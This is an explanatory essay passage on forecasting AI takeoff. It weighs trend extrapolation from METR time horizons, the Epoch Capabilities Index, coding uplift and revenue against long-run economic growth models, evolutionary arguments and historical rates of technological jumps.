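If a measure doubles every six months, a milestone at 100 times its present value is 3.3 years away, and one at 10,000 times is 6.6 years away. The choice of milestone value often affects the forecast date more than anything else. More data can improve the estimates of the doubling time and the present value, but it can't help much with the milestone value because no AI has reached the milestone yet.

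### Time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, where length is how long the task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do rather than how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

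*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found almost the same rate for the whole period, but a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent speedup came from the change of tasks, since the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

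METR's estimates are weakest for long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's central estimate was 12 hours, but Understanding AI points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, that interval spans 16 months of progress. Since May 2026, METR has labeled every measurement above 16 hours unreliable, so forecasters have to extrapolate from a trend whose latest points are the least reliable.

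METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that errors in measured time horizons affect forecast dates less when the trend is steep. If every horizon is ten times too long, the forecast date is too early by 14 months, the time 3.3 doublings take at the rate since 2023.

Trend extrapolation is less reliable when the milestone itself is uncertain. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the original timeline model for *AI 2027* on METR's time-horizon data, but Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of a month and a half, while Lifland thought it would need ten years. If horizons double every seven months, as in METR's trend, that disagreement alone shifts the forecast by almost four years.

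The table shows the waiting time from early 2026, when Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours. It assumes that the 80% horizon grows at the same rates as the 50% horizon.

| 80% horizon required | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days | 131 days at first, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.9 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years | 1.6 years |
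| One working year | 4.8 years | 3.2 years | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Ten working years | 6.6 years | 4.4 years | 3.0 years | 2.6 years |

METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. A computer grades them, they involve no other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes or limit resources. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong if the flaws lengthen every model's horizon by the same factor, because the measured growth rate would still be right and forecast dates would be too early by a fixed amount. A growing gap between tests and real work would be a much bigger problem.

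Naam argues that it is. He calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

OpenAI's figures suggest that how fast the time horizon grows depends on the success rate required. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to those figures gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves grew only from about 13 minutes to 16.

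Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and researchers may have given the agents different work as they improved. Still, agents got much better at sometimes finishing a long task but hardly any better at dependably finishing a short one, which could explain why METR and Naam reach such different conclusions from what looks like the same progress. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed a milder split in METR's own data, where the 50% and 80% horizons had previously moved together. The 80% horizon, or an even stricter one, is probably more useful for forecasting when a company could do without its engineers.

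METR has since tried a measure that is closer to research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human get the same improvement for the same money. The AI gets more improvement than the human below that budget and less above it. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of labor for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000, had horizons between zero and $3,300. The measure includes the cost of chips and failed ideas, which time horizon leaves out, but six models in one contest are not yet enough data to establish a trend.

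### Exponential or faster?

The last column of the table contains the most disputed assumption in this method. In the *AI 2027* timeline model, Lifland and Jurkovic gave about 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then infinitely many doublings take

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months,

and the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

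A physicist who writes as titotal criticized this curve in June 2025. The date at which it reaches infinity depends on the first doubling time and the 10%, but not on AI's starting capability, so an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. The physicist also drew a different curve, with the same number of adjustable parameters, that fitted METR's data equally well. It gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, by which time the first curve has already reached infinity. The eleven data points were too few to show which curve was right.

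In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that the doubling time depends on how capable AI is, so a curve that starts at 15 nanoseconds should also start with a much longer doubling time. This answers the objection about the starting point, but it doesn't show that the curve is right.

Forecasters who expect AI time horizons to grow faster than exponentially give two arguments. The first is that a superintelligence would beat people at tasks of every length. METR defines a task's length by how long it takes a person, so such an AI would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. The second is that the skills needed to move to longer tasks change as tasks get longer. Going from one minute to two mostly takes more specialized knowledge, which an AI has to learn field by field, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly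 takes planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and an AI that gets better at these skills gets better at all long tasks at once.

A commenter on Benjamin Todd's blog gave a good reason to doubt the second argument. Learning to finish projects of several weeks doesn't make a junior programmer able to lead one that lasts several years. titotal added that AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

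The argument from infinity is stronger, but it shows only that the curve must bend somewhere before superintelligence. Lifland's intuition is that the bend becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. METR can't measure horizons that long, so the available data don't cover the part of the curve where he expects a substantial bend. METR fits a plain exponential, which matched the data up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity.

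The choice of milestone also matters less on a faster curve. In the table, raising the requirement from one month to ten years adds 2.5 years on the 131-day exponential but only one year on the faster curve. Someone who accepts the faster curve can therefore be quite vague about what a superhuman coder needs and still get a narrow range of dates, though their confidence in that range rests entirely on the 10% figure.

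titotal found an outright mistake as well. The model's formula for how much AI speeds up research, run backward to 2022, gave a factor of about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing researchers down. Fixing this moved the forecast nine months later. Together with other corrections, it moved the median date for a superhuman coder, on Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

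A single benchmark stops being useful when AI solves nearly all of it, or when METR runs out of long tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this because new tests can extend its scale as AI masters the old ones.

A point on the index has no meaning by itself, but forecasters have related it to other measures. Naam reports that five points have corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the pace in the public record, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's figure of 131 days. At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year on its own version of the index, the same rule would give a doubling about every two months. Davidson and Houlden count a year of recent progress as a tenfold gain in effective compute, so 14 or 15 points is roughly a factor of ten in effective compute.

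Nobody knows whether an Automated Coder (AC) would score 180 or 220 on ECI, and at 14 points a year those scores are almost three years apart. Forecasters therefore use the index mostly to measure how fast AI is improving, and use something else to define the milestone.

ECI is better than time horizon for detecting feedback. Lifland expects time horizon to speed up eventually even if research doesn't, because of the argument about planning skills. He expects ECI to rise by a constant amount for each tenfold gain in effective compute, so if ECI accelerates, either effective compute is growing faster or the benchmarks are misleading.

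So far, the trend has clearly accelerated only at Anthropic. OpenAI tracks the frontier with an internal version of the index, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that this version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 1.17 times Epoch's 14 points a year, and the choice of benchmarks could explain the difference.

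### Labor uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to rely mainly on labor uplift in coding. Uplift is harder to measure than time horizon, since it depends on surveys and experiments that often give conflicting results, but it is much more closely connected to the milestone. A company that would rather lose all its engineers than its AI must be getting enormous uplift from that AI, whatever the AI's time horizon.

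The simplest version extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help at all. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

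| Changed input | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 2.7 | 13 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 4.2 | 30 |
| AC needs an uplift of 10 | 3.2 | 16 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 |

The target value affects this forecast less than the other inputs do. Raising it from 10 to 32 adds nine months, while the plausible starting values give dates two and a half years apart. Kokotajlo treated the starting value of 1.04 as something like a lower bound because it came from a METR trial that METR thought was biased downward. The starting value of 4 is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff.

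Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time also started from Anthropic's surveys. Staff estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo raised this doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend, then to five because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt had the impression that growth was slower.

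He argued that employees who exaggerate would still get the growth rate right, as long as they don't exaggerate more each time. That is true if they inflate the gain from AI by a constant factor, but not if they inflate their total speed. Dividing both survey figures by 1.2 gives uplifts of about 1.04 and 3.3, and almost six doublings in seven months instead of three and a half. Dividing by 1.5, roughly the error METR found among open-source developers in 2025, puts the earlier uplift below 1, where the method doesn't work. Small errors matter much more when uplift is close to 1 than when it is large.

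The growth law is also an assumption, based on a guess that getting from a 10% speedup to 20% is about as hard as getting from 100% to 200%. In the group's full model, growth speeds up near AC as the last tasks are automated. But uplift could instead stall if AI remained unable to do a few necessary tasks. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog also questioned the full model's threshold of about 32, suggesting that top programmers could far exceed it before any manager was ready to ask an AI first.

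If we take the 12 times that Anthropic's staff estimated in October literally as coding uplift, Anthropic would be less than one doubling, or about four months, away from Kokotajlo's 20 times. Very few people think Anthropic is that close, which is a reason to distrust the 12, the 20 or both.

A variant extrapolates uplift as a function of capability instead of time. Lifland and colleagues reason that each recent ECI point must have multiplied uplift by a larger factor than earlier points did, and they extrapolate that increase linearly. Their forecast shifts by five months depending on whether they trust the staff surveys or assume that meaningful automation began only in the past year.

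### Revenue

Revenue has a great advantage over benchmark scores and employees' reports of uplift because it depends on people outside the company. Companies can train a model to do well on a benchmark, and employees can overstate how much their tools help, but customers who pay ten times as much are probably getting something more useful.

The AI Futures Project fitted the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer to its ECI score and found a tenfold rise for every 15 points. Using ECI instead of the date lets the forecast speed up if AI starts to accelerate its own development, or slow down if companies build fewer data centers. The forecasters also adjusted the extrapolation. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they used a median of five to seven times because they expected growth to slow.

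Forecasting AC from revenue is difficult because it requires guessing how much money a company will make when it first automates its own coding, which the definition of AC doesn't specify. A company could earn a lot from AI that answers customers' questions and still need all its engineers. It could also keep an AC to itself and earn nothing from it directly. If the guess is wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast date is off by 14 to 17 months at the project's growth rates.

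Combined revenue growth can also accelerate when no company is growing faster than before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth was bound to speed up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If a company starts with a tenth of total revenue and keeps growing tenfold a year while the rest keeps growing 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

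Todd also tracks the rental price of AI chips. It had been falling about 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months in early 2026. A chip that rented for $2 an hour could run about ten copies of an AI at the level of GPT-5, while an American office worker costs around $50 an hour. If AI could replace such workers, companies would bid up the rent on chips until it reflected the value of what the AI workers produced. A steep and lasting rise would therefore be a sign that takeoff was near. Four months is too short to show whether the rise will last, and a chip shortage could also raise rents temporarily.

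### Research taste and automation levels

None of these measures tests whether AI can decide what to research, which is most of the difference between an AC and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). P-Zero Research tests this skill on problems where it can check whether the AI chose well. In preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 did as well as expert humans.

To turn such results into a date, Lifland and colleagues place AI within the range of human researchers, estimate how far it moves through that range as general capabilities improve, and extrapolate linearly until AI matches the best researcher. They use the recent, faster pace of progress but assume that it gets no faster. In the August 2026 settings, Lifland assumed that the best researcher's taste was worth four times the median researcher's. This ratio determines how much the company gains as AI moves through the range.

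This measure has a better endpoint than any other, because matching the best human researchers is close to the definition of SAR. The starting point is much less certain. Research that a tester can score is unlikely to be typical of research, and people inside the companies don't describe AI as their equal. In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's specialists credit people with most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and staff think they are still better than AI at picking promising directions. One who works on pretraining was not at all sure this would last.

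Automation levels are a more direct measure. Anthropic has published a graph that groups its research and development tasks by how much of the work AI does, and shows how the share of tasks in each group has changed. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate these trends to estimate when AI will do all of the tasks. Like their taste extrapolation, this leaves out any further speedup from automation.

The last few percent could take much longer than the trend suggests. OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The average can rise quickly while success on the hardest tasks barely improves, and SAR requires all of them. The list of tasks also changes, because researchers who no longer have to monitor training runs take on other work. At an automated share of 95%, the company could therefore be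 nearly finished or only starting on the hardest tasks.

### What trends say about takeoff

A straight-line extrapolation assumes that everything behind recent progress continues as before, including spending on chips, hiring and the help AI already gives to research. It is roughly a research-multiplier model in which the multiplier never rises. Milestones will arrive earlier than the extrapolated date if AI's contribution to research grows, and later if money or chips run short.

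Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. The assumption that progress will continue is harder to defend beyond a few years. Continuing to scale up after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

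An upward bend in the trend is evidence of feedback, and even a small one can change the forecast date by years. A milestone 60 ECI points away would take 4.3 years to reach at a steady 14 points a year, two years if that pace doubled every year, and 1.4 years if it doubled every six months. This sensitivity is why forecasts moved so much after METR's report on Anthropic, and why thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. A few noisy data points aren't enough to tell whether the pace has doubled only once or will keep doubling.

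A bend in a trend also doesn't show what caused it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This finding conflicts with METR's view that training compute was not the reason, but less than it appears to, because spending also covers staff, data and chips for running AI agents. If the money went on agents, that spending may even have been how the feedback worked.

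Extrapolating trends reveals little about what follows full automation, and several of the measures can't describe that period. The automated share of tasks can't rise above 100%. Uplift compares workers who have AI with workers who don't, so it becomes hard to interpret when there are no workers left to help. Time horizon depends on how long tasks take people, so it has no clear value for an AI that does things people can't do at all. ECI and revenue could keep rising, but their past trends come from years when humans did the research. Their growth after automation depends on the returns to research and the supply of chips, which forecasters have to estimate by other means.

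Extrapolation may also miss large changes before that point. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already partly do, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. Economists wrote in 2013 that computers could do only what programmers spelled out in rules, and a few years later that AI was essentially a technology for prediction. Both descriptions fitted the AI of the time. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions.

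Erdil sees the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of work that language models could affect (20%) by the share of that work worth automating (23%) and by the resulting productivity gain (about 18%). This gives 0.8%, which is reasonable for a slightly better chatbot but not for AI that learns to do most other jobs.

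Erdil would start from the human brain, which shows that about 10^24 operations of training are enough with the right algorithm. Evolution found that algorithm with at most about 10^45 operations, while AI developers had used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 by 2025. If the search is equally likely to succeed at each factor of ten between the developers' total and evolution's, and developers multiply their total by 1,000 by 2030, they have about a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to allow for possible errors in the model and treats the resulting 10% as a minimum.

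The criticism applies best to lists of present abilities. General measures such as ECI have kept rising as AI went from answering questions to writing software, even though nobody could have predicted which skills would raise the score next. Estimates based on the brain range from 10^30 to 10^45, which leaves too much room for judgment to help much in forecasting whether AI will automate research in 2028 or 2038. Trends are a better guide over two years, though Erdil's reasoning is a useful warning for ten-year forecasts.

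Lifland and Kokotajlo defend extrapolating trends mainly as better than relying on intuition. They argue that people have to make plans that depend on when AI will arrive, and that an explicit model at least lets critics find mistakes, as titotal did. In August 2026 Kokotajlo was also reassured that extrapolating time horizon, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date for AC. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the milestone values himself, the project admitted that its forecasters might have unconsciously favored familiar answers, and all three methods used the same model of AI progress.

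### How earlier extrapolations have fared

Recent forecasts have underestimated progress on benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it, and they have erred in both directions on what that progress means for research.

In METR's newer data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of one hour in February 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised the horizon to 3.3 hours a year later, but METR measured 12 hours, with a wide interval that started at 5. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* allowed for some acceleration and forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40. By the spring, Todd was estimating about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview from its other scores. He also expected its 80% horizon to be about six hours, but Naam's chart shows four, which suggests that six was too high.

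*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when companies could no longer rapidly expand reinforcement learning, but the public ECI record showed no sign of one by November 2026. The same post expected AI to double the speed of companies' research in early 2028, at a time horizon of about six months. In October 2026, METR found Anthropic's progress to be about twice as fast as before, while horizons on benchmarks were still far shorter than six months. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

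*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake at first. A comment thread on Second Thoughts cites an early grading in which uplift had reached only 17% of the scenario's prediction, while revenue had reached 80% and later exceeded the prediction. Partly for this reason, the group's next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), assumed much less help from AI before full automation and predicted automated coding three to five years later than *AI 2027* had. After METR's report on Anthropic, the forecasters moved their dates closer to those in *AI 2027*.

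## Long-run growth and historical precedents

Benchmark trends go back only a few years, but estimates of world economic output go back much further and include at least two periods when growth sped up enormously, after the invention of farming and during the industrial revolution. Some forecasters treat AI takeoff as a possible third such period and study the first two. These forecasters don't have to guess how good AI's research taste will be or how many chips a company will own, but they have very few cases to learn from, and much of the data concerns events thousands of years ago.

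### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) divides the past two million years into periods of steady exponential growth, which Hanson calls growth modes. His preferred model has three modes, and the change from one to the next can be sudden or gradual. It matches the estimates of world output with an average error of 1.7%.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Speedup over the previous mode | Growth in output during the mode |
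|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 144 times | At least 590-fold |

No economy came before hunting, so its speedup is relative to the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years.

Hanson assumes that the next speedup would be about as large as one of these. If it matched the most recent one, the new doubling time would be

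6.3 years / 144 ≈ 2.3 weeks.

The other two speedups give slightly more than two weeks and slightly more than one week. In a revision later that year, Hanson wrote that this evidence only weakly suggests such a mode within the next century. His simplest explanation for why the economy doesn't already grow that fast is that each mode requires a minimum economic size or level of technology.

The two-week estimate depends heavily on the choice of model. A simpler version that adds four exponentials together fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, but its estimates of the next doubling time range from under three weeks to four years.

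Hanson also checked what each model would have predicted from data ending in 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the following century. The plainer model predicted 35-fold growth, and the preferred one only 22-fold, because it put the full arrival of the industrial mode in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of that mode's doubling time hardly changed, so Hanson trusts the speeds more than the dates. The dates do look unreliable, since the preferred model's estimate for the next transition ranges from 1976 to 2120 depending on how he measures the length of a mode.

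### Roodman's accelerating growth

The same history could also be one long acceleration, with farming and industry as bumps along the way. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models it with an equation that is roughly

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shocks.

Here y is world output, and s and δ are constants. The shocks stand for events such as epidemics. B determines how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, for instance because more people come up with more ideas, which everyone can use.

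Suppose B is 1 and output takes 20 years to double. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast, so the next doubling takes ten years, the one after that five, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take

20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 40 years,

and output becomes infinite on a definite date. If growth were exponential, every doubling would take 20 years and this would never happen.

Output reaches infinity in finite time with any positive B, but it takes longer when B is smaller. Roodman made this point in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a critique by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that had stated the hypothesis with B equal to 1. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which makes each doubling take 68% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 20 years, all the doublings together take about 63 years.

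Roodman fits the model to data from 10,000 BC to 2019. The median date of the explosion, when output becomes infinite in the model, is 2047, with a standard error of eight years and practically no chance that the explosion never happens. Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Roodman doesn't believe output will really become infinite, since the model leaves out limits on energy and natural resources. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could grow enormously or collapse.

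The ancient data are very poor. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is a population estimate, which could be wrong by 100%, multiplied by a guess that people lived on $400 a year. But when he shifts all the figures down or up by their margins of error, the median date only moves to 2050 or 2043.

The bigger problem is recent growth, for which the data are good. Since 1960, growth has fallen further and further below what the model predicts. If we ignore δ and the shocks, the equation gives

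time until the explosion = 1 / (B × current growth rate).

The model's predicted explosion in 2047, 28 years after 2019, implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019. But world output had taken 19 years to double, which is 3.7% a year. At that rate, the formula puts the explosion 50 years away instead of 28. Hanson's preferred model has a similar problem, because it implies growth of more than 5% by 2020, eventually rising to almost 12%.

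The predicted date has also moved back nearly as fast as time has passed. With data ending in 2000, Roodman's median was 2031, so 19 more years of data delayed the predicted explosion by 16 years. The famous 1960 forecast by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot did worse. They fitted the same kind of curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026.

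Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both the long acceleration of growth and its recent steadiness by changes in family size. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas and produced still more output. This loop broke in the past 150 years or so, when richer families began to have fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that growth could accelerate again if more output once more led to more workers. AI could bring this about, because a company can use its income to run more AI workers. This is the best reason to take Roodman's curve seriously despite its recent failures, but it makes the forecast conditional on AI being able to replace human workers. The curve can't be used to predict when that will happen, so its date of 2047 has little value.

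There is also evidence that productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. A rise from 100 to 102 in a year is 2% growth, but the same two-point gain is only 1% once productivity reaches 200. In Roodman's notation, this corresponds to a B of −1 for productivity. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language account, Roodman responds to worries about slowdowns by pointing out that earlier ones ended in bursts of innovation. However, some of those slowdowns lasted for centuries.

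### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow far faster than it ever has. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable.

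In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts applied the same four-to-one ratio to the past, checking whether each doubling of output came after one that took no more than four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, it doubled in 6,000 years, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000. The second coincides with the start of farming. Growth during the industrial revolution fit the pattern.

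Output has doubled only about 15 times since 10,000 BC, according to Roodman's figures. Two exceptions in so few doublings are enough to make a fast takeoff conceivable, though both come from the period with the worst data.

Roodman's curve easily passes the test of whether output doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling, since with B at 0.55 the doubling just before a one-year doubling takes about a year and a half. Hanson's modes can fail this test. Even on the curve he uses to illustrate a gradual change to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, output falls short of doubling in those four years.

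*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that steady progress in AI can also fail the test, because AI may remain a small part of the economy until shortly before it becomes most of it. A commenter replied that this depends on how fast AI's output grows, and that the limit is about threefold a year if AI simply adds to what people produce. The table shows this calculation for an economy in which everything else grows by 3% a year.

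| Yearly growth in AI's output | AI's output when the first one-year doubling begins, relative to everything else | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 194% | 3.1-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | 97% | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| 5-fold | 32% | 1.5-fold | Fast |
| 10-fold | 12% | 1.3-fold | Fast |

The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025. If AI's output kept growing at that rate until it was a third the size of the rest of the economy, takeoff would be fast by this test, even if no AI model were much better than the one before it. Growth probably won't stay that high for so long. Slower adoption would make takeoff look slower, even if AI improved just as quickly.

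### The argument from evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that economic history is the wrong precedent. People reinvested their gains in better tools and more schooling, but they couldn't give themselves larger or faster brains, and an AI could do the equivalent. If human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, engineers who themselves run on those computers would need 18 months for the first doubling, nine for the second and 4.5 for the third, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky uses this example to show that a trend produced by human researchers may not last once the researchers change, not to forecast AI progress.

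He looks instead at the evolution of the human brain, the one known case of intelligence improving until it could build a civilization. Human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, so this improvement did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware. The improvement also doesn't seem to have slowed down. Getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from there to modern humans took about 1.8 million. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

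The human brain consumes about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation made the brain more efficient, a smaller brain could have saved energy. Brains grew instead, which also suggests that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable.

Evolution might have overcome falling returns by selecting more strongly for intelligence as time went on. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably did get stronger, but thinks there is a limit to how much this can explain. A mutation that improves its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the population, and takes about

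2 × ln(population) / s generations

to do so. An improvement a tenth as useful therefore has a tenth of the chance and takes ten times as long. If the returns had fallen steeply, the brain would almost have stopped evolving.

Christiano disagrees about what the comparison with chimpanzees shows, because evolution wasn't selecting them for the ability to build things. A small change in what it did select for could therefore produce a huge change in that ability. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can, which should make progress in usefulness smoother. Another difficulty, which Yudkowsky himself raises, is that humans may owe much of their success to language and the knowledge they accumulated through it, and that gain could happen only once. He thinks AI systems that can copy skills directly from one another might still gain a good deal more from sharing knowledge,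 but accepts that this second gain could be much smaller than the first.

The evolutionary evidence is a fairly good argument against steeply diminishing returns up to human-level intelligence. It is weaker evidence about what happens above that level, and it can't distinguish a takeoff of six months from one of ten years. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his model makes only vague, qualitative predictions.

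Yudkowsky's dispute with Hanson is partly about how to use precedents. Hanson argues that people who reason from the details of a case forget how quickly their errors add up, and that they always find reasons why their own case is exceptional. Yudkowsky replies that precedents work best when the new case closely resembles the old ones, as this year's Christmas shopping resembles last year's. Forecasters disagree about which cases resemble takeoff. Hanson compares it to the arrival of farming, the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it to the steady improvement of computer chips, and one online commenter compares it to prophecies of a new world, none of which have come true.

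### Jumps in past technologies

AI can also be compared with earlier technologies. If many of them improved in sudden leaps, AI might too. AI Impacts measures the size of a leap by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the previous rate of progress. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2% a year and one invention raised it sevenfold, the leap was equal to about 100 years of progress.

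AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equivalent to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 of at least 100 years. Many of these jumps depend on how the researchers drew the earlier trend. Only ten events produced a jump of at least 100 years that clearly broke with the past. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counts another five events with clear jumps of between ten and 100 years, and notes that the researchers were looking for cases of abrupt progress.

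AI Impacts studied these technologies because somebody had suggested that they might contain sudden leaps, so its ten events in 38 trends probably overstate how common such leaps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this by looking at 50 technologies. It finds 12 with big jumps and guesses that about a third of those would survive closer study, which leaves four out of 50, or 8%. The post suggests that even this may be too high. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, calls the base rate extremely low and finds none of the arguments for a large jump in AI convincing.

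The 8% also applies to a technology's whole history. If that history lasts a century and a jump is equally likely at any time, the chance of one in a given decade is less than 1%. A forecaster who expects a jump just when AI automates research therefore needs a specific reason for that timing, such as a feedback loop.

But a takeoff can be fast without a leap. At the Epoch Capabilities Index's usual 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be a single advance of 140 points. Even Claude Mythos Preview was only about four months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's version of the index. If a company produced a new model every month, each better than the last by half a year of normal progress, it would make six years of progress in one year without any jump that AI Impacts would count. The rarity of leaps in other technologies is therefore a good reason to doubt that one breakthrough will take AI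 from human level to superintelligence overnight, but it is weak evidence against a takeoff of one or two years.

### From economic growth to takeoff speed

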